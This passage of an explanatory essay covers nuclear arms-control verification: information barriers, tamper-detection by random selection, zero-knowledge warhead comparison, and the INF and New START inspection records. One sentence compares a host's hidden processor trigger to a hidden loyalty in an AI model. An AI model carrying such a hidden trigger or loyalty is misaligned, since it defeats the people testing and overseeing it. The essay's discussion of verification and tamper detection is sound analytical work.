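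Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments then sent teams of experts to Votkinsk. George Look, an American representative to the Special Verification Commission, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry led the teams, which spent five days reviewing the equipment and procedures with the people who worked there. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the resulting changes addressed the Soviet concerns without preventing the scanner from serving its purpose under the memorandum. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning missiles as they left the plant.

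According to Lifflander, Washington called the incident a treaty "ambiguity" and not a violation, which probably made it easier for both governments to settle the dispute without admitting fault. It also helped that the inspectors could look inside a canister when they could not scan it. But this apparently used up one of their eight canister openings a year, so they could not have checked every missile this way if the dispute had continued.

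The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2019) found that technical solutions in arms control commissions had sometimes made it politically easier to resolve more serious disputes, and that this works best when both parties want to avoid a political conflict. That was the case at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had specific objections that engineers could address and both governments wanted the treaty to continue. If Moscow had wanted to stop the scans altogether, it could have kept raising new safety questions, and five days of expert talks would probably have achieved much less.

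### IAEA seals, cameras and shared equipment

IAEA equipment must often work for months without an inspector present. The standard safeguards agreement lets the Agency use its own instruments, check the calibration of the plant's instruments, and apply seals where the state has agreed to them. Seals and cameras help the Agency determine whether anyone has moved nuclear material between visits, so inspectors do not have to remeasure all of it each time.

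A common IAEA seal is a small metal cap that encloses the ends of a wire. The Agency records unique marks inside the cap before using it. An inspector later removes the seal and takes it to a laboratory, where staff compare the marks with the record. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre, and some electronic models record when someone opened and closed the loop. Modern surveillance cameras can add a digital signature to each image, which lets the Agency detect later changes to it.

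An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened a container, and a valid signature is evidence that nobody altered an image after the camera took it. But a signature cannot show that the camera was pointing at the right place or that the scene was genuine. Kouzes and colleagues recommend using seals and cameras together, because a host would then have to defeat both at once. They also note that the IAEA uses "authentication" for checking data, while American arms control experts use the word for checking equipment.

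Seals and cameras can show that something has happened, but they cannot stop a host from breaking a seal or turning off the power. When something has happened, the Agency has to find out whether any material has moved, usually by measuring it again, which requires access to the plant.

The IAEA also shares some equipment with regional inspectorates, including ABACC in Argentina and Brazil and the European Commission's nuclear inspectors, who work under the Euratom treaty. Sharing saves money, and a plant does not need two sets of cameras in the same room. But each inspectorate then relies on equipment that the other may have installed or repaired.

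If ABACC alone controlled a shared camera, the IAEA would have to trust Brazil and Argentina, the two countries it was supposed to be checking. Instead, both agencies can seal the equipment and keep their own copies of the data, so the IAEA can use the same camera as ABACC and still reach its own conclusion.

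## Instruments that must hide what they measure

The IAEA and ABACC can share a camera because both are allowed to see the pictures. But in a nuclear warhead inspection, the host often cannot show inspectors the measurement that would convince them.

The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties mostly avoided this problem. Their inspectors counted covered reentry vehicles, and START I's neutron detectors only had to show that an object was not nuclear. A treaty on dismantling warheads would require inspectors to tell real warheads from dummies. Otherwise, the host could dismantle a dummy and hide the real weapon.

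### What a warhead's radiation reveals

Each isotope of uranium or plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector sorts the rays by energy into a spectrum, whose peaks identify the isotopes. Their heights depend on how much of each isotope is present and on what the rays passed through on their way out. A spectrum that proves an object contains weapons plutonium can therefore also reveal the plutonium's composition and something about the layers around it.

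British weapons scientists tested what instruments could reveal about their own warheads, including the Trident warhead still in service. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reports that fairly simple instruments could detect the nuclear material from outside. More precise instruments sometimes let the scientists estimate the material's mass and arrangement, and the scientists concluded that someone might work out design information from the raw data.

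Neutron beams can be just as revealing. In *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, Zalavadia and colleagues (2026) sent neutrons from a portable source through uranium and plutonium samples and recorded which energies the samples absorbed. Within two hours they had enough data to identify the materials, and they estimated the isotopic composition to within 5 per cent of the known value for uranium and 6 per cent for plutonium.

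A rival could use such data to model the host's weapons, and other states could use it to build their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not lawfully show the data to inspectors from the IAEA or from a country without nuclear weapons.

In July 1989 the Soviet Union nevertheless let American scientists measure one of its warheads and keep the full spectrum. The Soviets wanted START to limit long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but the United States, which had the advantage in these weapons, argued that nobody could verify a limit. The warhead was on a shorter-range missile aboard the *Slava*, a cruiser in the Black Sea. A private organization, the Natural Resources Defense Council, brought five Americans. The U.S. government discouraged the trip because it did not want to set a precedent for a return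 visit by the Soviets.

The Americans placed a gamma-ray detector outside the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, and ran it for about 20 minutes. The spectrum showed uranium-235, plutonium-239 and traces of uranium-232. From the uranium-232, the scientists concluded that the uranium had come from reprocessed reactor fuel. Soviet scientists flew a neutron detector past the ship by helicopter, 30 and 80 metres away. They detected a neutron source but could not identify the type of warhead.

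Cliff and colleagues report that most analysts believe the American spectrum gave away no sensitive design information. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, suggested that the two sides took only a single reading to protect such information, since readings from several distances might have revealed the weapon's stages and the space between them. But the papers that followed, which included theoretical models of warheads, are probably the most precise public information on how a real warhead is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026).

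The experiment showed that identifying a warhead is easy when the host allows close access and hides nothing. It did not change the negotiations much. The two governments left the missiles out of START, agreed separately on a limit of 880 and never repeated the measurements.

### From detector to green light

An information barrier lets inspectors use a spectrum without seeing it. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) divides such a device into a power supply and five working parts. The team works at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons and treaty equipment.

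The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse, and a ray with more energy produces a larger pulse. A second part amplifies and shapes the pulses. A third counts the pulses of each size, which gives the spectrum. A processor applies a test both sides have agreed on to the spectrum, and the last part turns on a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail.

The spectrum never leaves the box. Shielding prevents radio signals from carrying it out and the host from sending commands in. The device should erase its data after each measurement, contain no secrets when off, and reveal nothing if it breaks down.

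Kouzes and colleagues explain that the agreed test can either check for particular attributes, such as the ratio of two isotopes, or compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. A template match is harder to fake, but the template is itself secret, and the inspectors first need a warhead they believe is real.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA chose attributes for the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and involved nearly 200 meetings. They wanted the Agency to monitor nuclear material from weapons programmes without learning how the weapons worked. Their experts reviewed the IAEA's usual methods and found that all of them could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on three conditions for a pass:

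- The object contains plutonium.
- It has no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as weapons plutonium does.
- The mass of the plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

A gamma-ray spectrum was enough to check the first two conditions, but the third also required a neutron count. The parties had to agree on the minimum mass in advance, because even a yes-or-no answer reveals information. If inspectors knew that an object contained less than eight kilograms of plutonium and could change the minimum before each measurement, each answer could halve the range of possible masses. Ten answers could narrow that range to about eight grams, if the instrument were precise enough.

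The experts built and demonstrated a prototype. Their working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But the group had chosen a modest job. The IAEA would accept secret objects without establishing that they came from warheads, so any object with enough plutonium of the right composition would have passed.

The group also did not settle what should happen if an object failed, or how the IAEA could be sure that nobody had tampered with the device. If the IAEA built the device, the two states might need 18 months to review it. The group preferred to have the states build several copies, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and seal the others.

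The initiative ended for political reasons before anyone had to try this. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores from its weapons, but Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement, and new governments in both countries had other priorities.

### Both sides want the last look

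An information barrier puts certification and authentication in conflict. The host wants the device to reveal as little as possible, but that leaves inspectors with less evidence for checking its answer. Each side will also want to be the last to examine the device in private, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012). Inspectors who go last could add a hidden transmitter or a memory chip, and a host who goes last could rig the answer.

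Suppose the host adds a few lines to the processor's program so that the light turns green whenever the spectrum contains a faint peak at one unusual energy. The device would work correctly in every ordinary test. But the host could hide a small radioactive source that emits at that energy in a dummy, and the inspectors would see a green light. Testing would be unlikely to reveal the trigger, because the inspectors would have to guess the energy. A hidden loyalty in an AI model could be hard to find for the same reason.

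Even ordinary tests are difficult. To test a plutonium detector properly, inspectors would need several kilograms of plutonium, which would belong to the host and have to stay in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues doubt that inspectors could put a test object in the device without the host knowing which one it was. An electronic pulse generator could simulate the radiation, but it would not test the detector itself.

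The parties cannot solve the problem by buying a commercial device. Brotz (2019), in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, argues that the real supplier is whichever side last had sole control of the equipment. If the host bought a commercial detector and kept it until the inspectors arrived, the inspectors would have to treat it as supplied by the host.

Programmable chips make checking much harder, because two chips that look identical can run different programs. If both sides trust one copy of a program, they can compare another copy with it bit by bit. But someone must first establish that the original does everything the parties agreed on and nothing else. Brotz calls checking the original a functional comparison and expects it to leave some doubt even when the program passes.

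The host's demands are usually stricter than the inspectors'. The host wants complete certainty that no secrets will leak, while the inspectors have to settle for what MacArthur and colleagues call "appropriate" confidence. They think the balance is restored because the host will be the inspecting party on the next visit and either side can veto a design it does not trust. However, they assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, which leaves out the government an inspector should worry about most, one that signs a treaty while planning to cheat.

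### Designing the device together

The two sides can start by designing the device together. They want many of the same things, including simple circuits, complete documentation and no parts that only one of them understands.

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Norwegian experts had warned that countries without nuclear weapons might not trust a barrier they had no part in developing. They had also pointed out that a host could cheat by removing some of the nuclear material from a real warhead before the measurement, or by building an imitation that emitted similar radiation.

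The two countries agreed on one design, and each built a prototype. The device was lightweight, ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial parts. It recorded a gamma-ray spectrum, compared it with the declared material, turned on a green or red light and immediately deleted the data. To avoid sharing weapons secrets, the partners designed it to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope they could put in a mock weapon.

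They also rehearsed inspections in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb, and British experts played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. Neither team tried to cheat.

The project showed that a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons could design and build such a device together. It did not test whether the device could catch a dishonest host. The prototype checked only whether the isotope was present, so it would have missed the first kind of cheating the Norwegians had described, as long as the host left some of the material in place.

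Designing a device jointly also does not show that the finished device matches the drawings. Inspectors could swap and examine the parts of the British–Norwegian prototype, even after a measurement, except for the data-processing module. They could not examine that module once the device had been used, although it would have been the best place to hide a trigger.

### Parts large enough to check

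Inspection would be easier if the parts were big enough to see. A modern chip can contain millions of transistors with features about 50 nanometres wide, too small for X-ray inspection. Some researchers have suggested using 1980s computers, whose chips are simpler and much better understood. This helps, but both sides still have to check the computers' stored programs.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an information barrier that uses no computer. Its circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, most of them common and about a centimetre in size. Inspectors can X-ray the parts, test them one by one or cut them open. The detector's raw signal passes through only 15 of them, so the host knows where a leak could occur.

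The circuit counts neutrons from a pulsed beam during two time windows. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. The first window, 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse, covers neutrons with energies around 8.8 electronvolts, which uranium-235 strongly absorbs. The second, 95 to 105 microseconds after the pulse, covers energies at which neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a strong effect. Inspectors read the two counts from a row of lights and divide the first by the second. Without the second count, a host might imitate uranium-235 with a material that blocks neutrons of all energies.

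In the test, a thin foil of highly enriched uranium stood in for a real warhead and a plate of depleted uranium, which contains little uranium-235, stood in for a dummy. The ratio was 0.372 for the foil and 0.482 for the plate, a difference of six standard deviations. Two measurements of the foil on different days gave almost the same result.

This is good evidence that inspectors can tell two kinds of uranium apart without a computer or a full spectrum. But the conditions were much easier than in a real inspection. The objects were flat and thin, and the researchers had no plutonium to test. They based the result on the two days when the neutron source was stable. At other times the counts from identical set-ups varied by more than 15 per cent in a day.

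Even with the simple circuit, the inspectors would have to authenticate the detector, its high-voltage supply, the cables and the neutron source. Someone could also replace a resistor with a disguised chip, and the researchers have not yet worked out how many parts the two sides would have to destroy to rule this out.

### Choosing among duplicates

The random selection that Kouzes and colleagues recommend also lets both sides examine the equipment in private. In the procedure that MacArthur and colleagues propose, the host first checks and approves several identical devices. The inspectors then choose one of these approved devices to measure the warhead and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The rest stay under joint seal as spares.

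Suppose the host supplies ten devices, the inspectors randomly choose one to use and four to dismantle, and dismantling a device always reveals tampering. If the host alters two devices, there is a 2/10 chance that the inspectors use one of them. They then dismantle four of the other nine, so there is a 5/9 chance that the second altered device is not among them. The chance that the inspectors use an altered device without detecting the tampering is therefore 2/10 × 5/9 = 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

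| Devices altered | Inspectors discover the tampering | Altered device in use, tampering undiscovered | Unaltered device in use, tampering undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 7 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Altering two devices gives the host its best odds of success, but the inspectors would catch it two times out of three. A cautious host would alter only one, because it would succeed almost as often and the risk of discovery would fall to 40 per cent.

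An 11 per cent chance of being fooled may still seem high to the inspectors. If they chose from ten new devices on every visit, a host that altered two each time would have only about a 1 per cent chance of fooling them twice in a row. But if they used the same device for years, the host would need to succeed only once.

These odds depend on the assumption that dismantling always reveals tampering. If the inspectors had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing it in each altered device, the host's best odds would rise to 18 per cent, with four devices altered. If the chance were 10 per cent, the host could alter all ten and succeed 66 per cent of the time. An undetectable flaw in a chip used in all ten devices would defeat the method.

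The calculation also assumes that nobody tampers with the devices after they are chosen. The inspectors have to guard the chosen device inside the host's building until the measurement, and protect the others on the way home. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to carry it out in practice is poorly understood.

Kowitt and colleagues describe a version for equipment that the inspecting party supplies. The host destroys all but two of *n* copies to check them, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the probability of undetected tampering at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. This is the chance that two altered copies are the two that survive. A single altered copy would survive 20 per cent of the time, so the lower figure applies only if cheating requires both surviving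 copies to be altered.

### Parts from both sides

Each side could also supply some of the instrument's parts. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes letting each party provide the modules that matter most to it, in a form the other can still trust. Polack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could supply alternating modules, so that each would control what went into the other's modules and see what came out.

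In their design, data moves only from the detector to the light, so a processor with a secret program could not send a command back to change how the detector worked. The designers also want to give the processor a much coarser spectrum, because it cannot leak detail it never receives. One Sandia system analyses only 16 energy bands, although its electronics record 1,024.

In a newer Sandia design, described in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, and the inspecting party supplies the firmware, the program that runs on it. Each side receives the result on its own unit. The host therefore knows that the hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspectors know that the program calculates the right answer.

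Each side would probably still have reason to distrust what the other supplied. The host's hardware might not run the program as written, and a trigger could be built into the circuit. The inspectors' program might leak secrets through the timing of its answers. The host would therefore have to study the program and the inspectors the chip, but neither would have to check a whole device built by the other.

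Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States have tested how a host's checks affect inspectors' confidence in their own equipment. They set up a series of arms control simulations building on the British–Norwegian project, according to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018). In June 2022 they completed a demonstration at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. One of the three European partners played the inspecting party and gave Y-12 a wired device for monitoring an item in custody. The plant put the device through its certification procedures, and the partners studied whether the inspectors could still trust the device's data afterward.

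The demonstration took place in a real weapons plant, under realistic restrictions. But the device was not an information barrier, and Sandia had developed it, so the American host was checking an American design. The four countries were also close partners. A Russian or Chinese device would have been a much harder test.

### Comparing two objects without recording either

Inspectors would not need a secret spectrum if they could show directly that two objects were the same. This idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Princeton researchers applied it to warheads around 2014 (R&D World, *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements*, 2017).

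In the Princeton method, neutrons pass through the object and reach an array of detectors. The host preloads each detector with a secret number of counts, chosen so that a real warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If 300 neutrons reach one detector through a real warhead and 800 reach another, the host can preload 700 counts in the first and 200 in the second. Both then end at about 1,000, and the inspectors see only random variation. If 500 neutrons reach the first detector through a dummy, its total is 1,200 and the inspectors can see the difference.

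The host might prepare one set of detectors for the real warhead and another for a dummy. To guard against this, the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object. With two objects and two sets, they would choose the wrong pairing half the time and see a pattern that reveals the mismatch. After ten rounds with newly prepared detectors, the host would have less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection.

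The inspectors still have to trust a measurement they do not control. Peter Marleau, a Sandia physicist, raised this problem at a meeting in Beijing in 2015. In his *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (2015), the host owns the preloaded detectors, the measurement and the result, so the inspectors may wonder whether a relevant measurement took place. They would see the same flat image if the host had loaded every detector with 1,000 counts and blocked the neutrons.

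Marleau and two colleagues developed a method called CONFIDANTE that needs no preloading. A single detector sits inside a rotating cylinder, between the two objects being compared. The pattern of openings on one half of the cylinder is the reverse of the pattern on the other half. When an opening lets in radiation from one object, the opposite part of the cylinder blocks the corresponding radiation from the other. If the objects are identical and correctly placed, the detector counts at a constant rate. The inspectors can watch the count live and could run the measurement themselves.

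The team tested CONFIDANTE at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with two identical half-spheres of plutonium dioxide. The count stayed constant for the identical pair and varied when the team compared two different objects. The test showed that the method works on simple objects that both sides know. A slight misalignment could reveal the outline of a real warhead, so Marleau suggested reducing the data to a single number before anyone saw it.

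Comparison methods show only that two objects match, and two dummies can match. The parties therefore need one warhead that both accept as real. They could take it from a deployed missile chosen at random by the inspectors, much as inspectors chose missiles for warhead counts under New START. To deceive them, the host would have had to put dummies on missiles it relied on for its defence. The inspectors would then have to keep the warhead under seal or in sight for as long as they used it as a reference.

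Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a foil to hide the measurement. It contains some of the same isotopes as the warhead, but only the host knows how much. The foil changes the readings for both objects in the same way, so the inspectors can compare them without being able to calculate what is inside. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that measuring objects in a neutron beam from several angles could reveal differences in both material and shape. With a similar beam, the measurements would take less than an hour in total. Kowitt and colleagues also used a foil with their simple circuit, but have not yet tested whether they can detect a dummy with the right material and the wrong shape.

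Many readings from such a system may together reveal a lot, even though a single reading reveals very little. Fichtlscherer and colleagues simulated a related method that uses X-rays and produces only one number per measurement. From 1,030 such numbers, each with 1 per cent noise, they reconstructed spheres of up to three layers, loosely modelled on a warhead. They assumed that the object was perfectly round and that they knew where its centre was, and they left out the foil. The result gives a host good reason to limit the number of readings and to be sceptical of a promise that they reveal nothing, though it does not show that anyone could break the full system.

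Chinese scientists are working on the problem too. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines zero-knowledge verification with deep learning. The study builds on the American research, so the two countries' experts share at least some ideas.

### Why no treaty has used one

No arms control treaty has used an information barrier. In 2020 Polack and colleagues wrote that only one radiation detector had been used under a nuclear weapons limitation treaty, the simple neutron counter of INF and START. INF inspectors used it on real warheads, but not to confirm that they were warheads. According to Kowitt and colleagues, by 2026 no state had tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

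Technical difficulty is only part of the explanation. Washington and Moscow chose to limit missiles and bombers, which are large and easy to count, and treated them as a reasonable measure of how many warheads each side could deliver. While they did, they had no need to look inside a warhead. The Trilateral Initiative came closest to using a barrier, but ended with a working prototype and no agreement to use it.

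## What the inspections found and why they stopped

No treaty used an information barrier, but inspectors with simpler tools made more than 1,700 visits under the INF Treaty and New START alone. They usually found what the host had declared. No inspector is publicly known to have discovered a missile that the host had hidden. This could be because inspections deterred cheating, because nobody was cheating anyway, or because the cheating happened where inspectors never went.

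### What inspectors confirmed

Between 1988 and 2001 the United States carried out 851 INF inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. American inspectors visited 133 sites and their counterparts visited 31, the Acronym Institute reports. In Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001), a Russian general counted only 440 inspections by his side. He may have left out inspections by Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which shared the Soviet Union's inspection rights after 1991.

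Most of these were not surprise visits. Quotas limited each side to 185 short-notice inspections over the 13 years, so at least 666 of the American inspections were of other kinds. For the others, teams checked the first declarations in the summer of 1988, watched missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed.

Richter reports in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the first round of inspections generally confirmed the two sides' data. Inspectors also measured and weighed the banned missiles, and later teams used these figures as their standard. Inspectors then watched crews crush, burn or blow up the missiles and, in Siberia, fire 72 SS-20s without warheads. By the end of May 1991, the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 declared missiles, ahead of the treaty's deadlines.

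Inspectors who watch a crew blow up a missile have very good evidence that it no longer exists, but they cannot tell from this whether the owner declared all its missiles. The treaty also covered only American and Soviet weapons, so it did not require East Germany to destroy its 24 SS-23s, a type the Soviet Union had to destroy. The last of them survived until November 1991.

START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency said American teams would visit 65 places in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and teams from those countries would visit 38 in the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that both arsenals were well below the treaty's limits by the time it expired.

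According to *Russians make history as START draws to end* (Knee 2009), Russian inspectors made their last START I warhead inspection at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming in September 2009. New START did not come into force until February 2011. In between, for the first time in more than 20 years, the United States could not inspect nuclear forces in Russia, as Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, pointed out in an article quoted by Bronk (2010).

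In 2011 each side used all 18 of its New START inspections, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. When Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce its own about a day later, Gottemoeller told reporters in a briefing covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. At 18 inspections per side per year, nine years would give a total of 324, so both sides apparently used almost every visit they had.

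### Covers, canisters and launchers

Most disputes were about access. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), a hostile assessment of the treaty, lists several from START I that the State Department reported to Congress in 2005. Russia sometimes put such large covers over its warheads that inspectors could not confirm how many were underneath. It also stopped inspectors from measuring the canisters of SS-24 missiles on railway launchers, and kept SS-25 launchers outside their declared areas for long periods.

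When Russia used an oversized cover, inspectors could no longer rule out a hidden warhead, though the cover did not prove there was one. New START helped by letting them measure hard covers beforehand, but it set no maximum size.

The two countries settled the dispute over the SS-25 launchers when Russia restored the access inspectors had lost, agreeing to let them visit the site where it kept the launchers and count warheads there. The Heritage Foundation still found the episode worrying, because Russia had shown that it could operate mobile missiles for long periods from sites very unlike their normal bases.

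### The 9M729 missile

The most serious accusation of cheating on the INF Treaty came from American intelligence, long after the inspections ended in 2001. That year, a US official said each country could still check on the other using satellites and other ways of collecting data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

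American officials eventually said that Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long test flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The accusation therefore depended on evidence that Russia had used the same missile in both sets of tests. Inspectors visiting a base would not have seen that evidence.

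Russia replied that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow, but American officials stayed away.

Their presence would probably not have settled the matter. The treaty defined the range of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly in its standard design until it ran out of fuel. Visitors could have measured the canister, but range also depends on the engine, the fuel and the missile's weight. With closer access, American engineers might have calculated a range above 500 kilometres, but Russia could have rejected their assumptions. A test flight would have measured the range directly, but Russia would have prepared the missile and could have put in less fuel.

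Richter points out that by then the two governments had no jointly collected data to help resolve the dispute. They could not revive the inspections or agree on how to distinguish permitted new missiles from banned ones.

Inspectors would probably have missed the 9M729 even if the INF inspections had continued. After May 1991, short-notice visits only confirmed that former missile sites were still closed. Gottemoeller argued that monitors at a factory gate would not have detected the missile either. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, replied that the monitors' job was to count missiles at declared factories, while national intelligence looked for secret ones. Smith had analysed New START for the Senate Intelligence Committee and was one of the treaty's sharpest critics, so its opponents and defenders largely agree on this point.

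### Whether ten warhead counts a year were enough

Smith's first complaint about New START is that each side could count the warheads on only ten missiles a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of the other's force. This sample was too small to prove whether Russia had more than 1,550 warheads in total, even if inspectors found an extra warhead on one missile or all ten counts were correct. START I had instead assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, based on what it could carry, so the United States could count most of the missiles by satellite and multiply.

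Even a correct count might not have mattered much. New START did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry in flight tests, so a missile could legally carry one warhead on the day of an inspection and have room for several more. Smith cites an estimate that Russia could quickly increase the number of warheads on its missiles by about a third, and the United States by even more. US intelligence thought Russia was more likely to prepare for such a build-up than to cheat on the limit. The Senate required the president to certify every year that US intelligence would give timely warning of it, and the Obama and Trump administrations both did.

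Mobile missiles added to the problem because Russia could legally build any number of spares, and Americans no longer counted them at the Votkinsk gate. Smith warned that Russia could secretly build launchers in ordinary-looking truck factories and load the spare missiles onto them in a crisis. Monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna had cost the United States about $12.4 million a year under the INF Treaty, which Smith considered a small price. The Heritage Foundation also found that inspectors could not choose a mobile launcher at a maintenance facility for a warhead count.

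Defenders of the treaty replied that a smaller force needed fewer inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that Russia had about 35 sites to inspect, compared with about 70 under START I. New START's 18 annual visits could therefore cover about half the sites, while START I's 28 could cover 40 per cent. Some New START visits also collected information that had previously required two visits.

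Ten random counts could also discourage a false declaration more than Smith's percentages suggest. In March 2022 Russia declared 1,474 warheads on 526 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Suppose 460 of the 526 were missiles and Russia wanted to hide 150 extra warheads on them.

| Extra warheads on each altered missile | Missiles altered | Chance of discovery in 10 counts | Chance of discovery in 20 counts |
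|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 98% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 75 | 83% | 97% |
| 3 | 50 | 68% | 90% |
| 5 | 30 | 49% | 74% |

These figures assume that inspectors choose missiles at random and make all ten visits to missile bases. Russia would do best to put the extra warheads on a few missiles, but even then it would have only an even chance of avoiding detection in the first year. A discovery would prove that Russia had made a false declaration, though not that the total was above 1,550. Smith proposed treating any such discrepancy as a violation of the limit.

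Smith accepted that Russia appeared to have complied with New START, but noted that "we've never found anything successfully hidden". Ten counts a year were probably enough to protect the treaty's limit, but no number of counts could have stopped a government from rapidly building up its forces after leaving the treaty.

### When enough access is too much

The critics wanted more inspection, but more inspection also gives a rival more information to use against the host in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating alone does not explain this, because a state could in principle ease that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

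In their model, one state might secretly build new weapons, and the other offers it a better political settlement if it does not. In each period a secret programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the other state still detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which rises with the amount of access. The chance that a cheater loses its reward is therefore *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Let *S* be the value of that reward and *G* the cheater's gain if it acquires the weapons. Leaving out the small discount the model applies to future gains, cheating does not pay if:

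[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Suppose the programme costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, the weapons would be worth 40, and the reward is worth 10. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7, so to deter cheating, the chance of losing the reward must be at least 70 per cent. Inspections must therefore detect at least 62.5 per cent of failed attempts.

But the access that inspectors need may also reveal where the host keeps its forces and how weak they are. Beyond a certain point, the inspecting party would gain more by using this knowledge to attack than by keeping the agreement. The host can foresee this and will refuse that much access. If the host can safely accept inspections with a detection rate of up to 80 per cent, the two states can agree on any rate between 62.5 and 80 per cent. If it can safely accept only 50 per cent, they cannot agree, although both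 would be better off with an agreement. If access gave the inspecting party no military advantage, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this argument well. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could monitor the limits through spies and newspapers instead of inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev had a similar worry 30 years later.

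In the early INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. Permanent monitoring at one factory revealed much less than such inspections would have. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous. According to Coe and Vaynman, these leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet military power.

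This suggests that a government's estimate of the risk can change faster than the secrets themselves. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives more weight to domestic politics. Political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict, so an agreement that had seemed hopeless may become worth trying if it includes strict inspections. The two explanations are compatible, because an inspection's design affects how much it reveals, while politics affects how much a government is willing to reveal.

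### Iraq's fear of the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to carry out inspections. UNSCOM's inspectors worked for the United Nations, but the United States, which supplied some of them, was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

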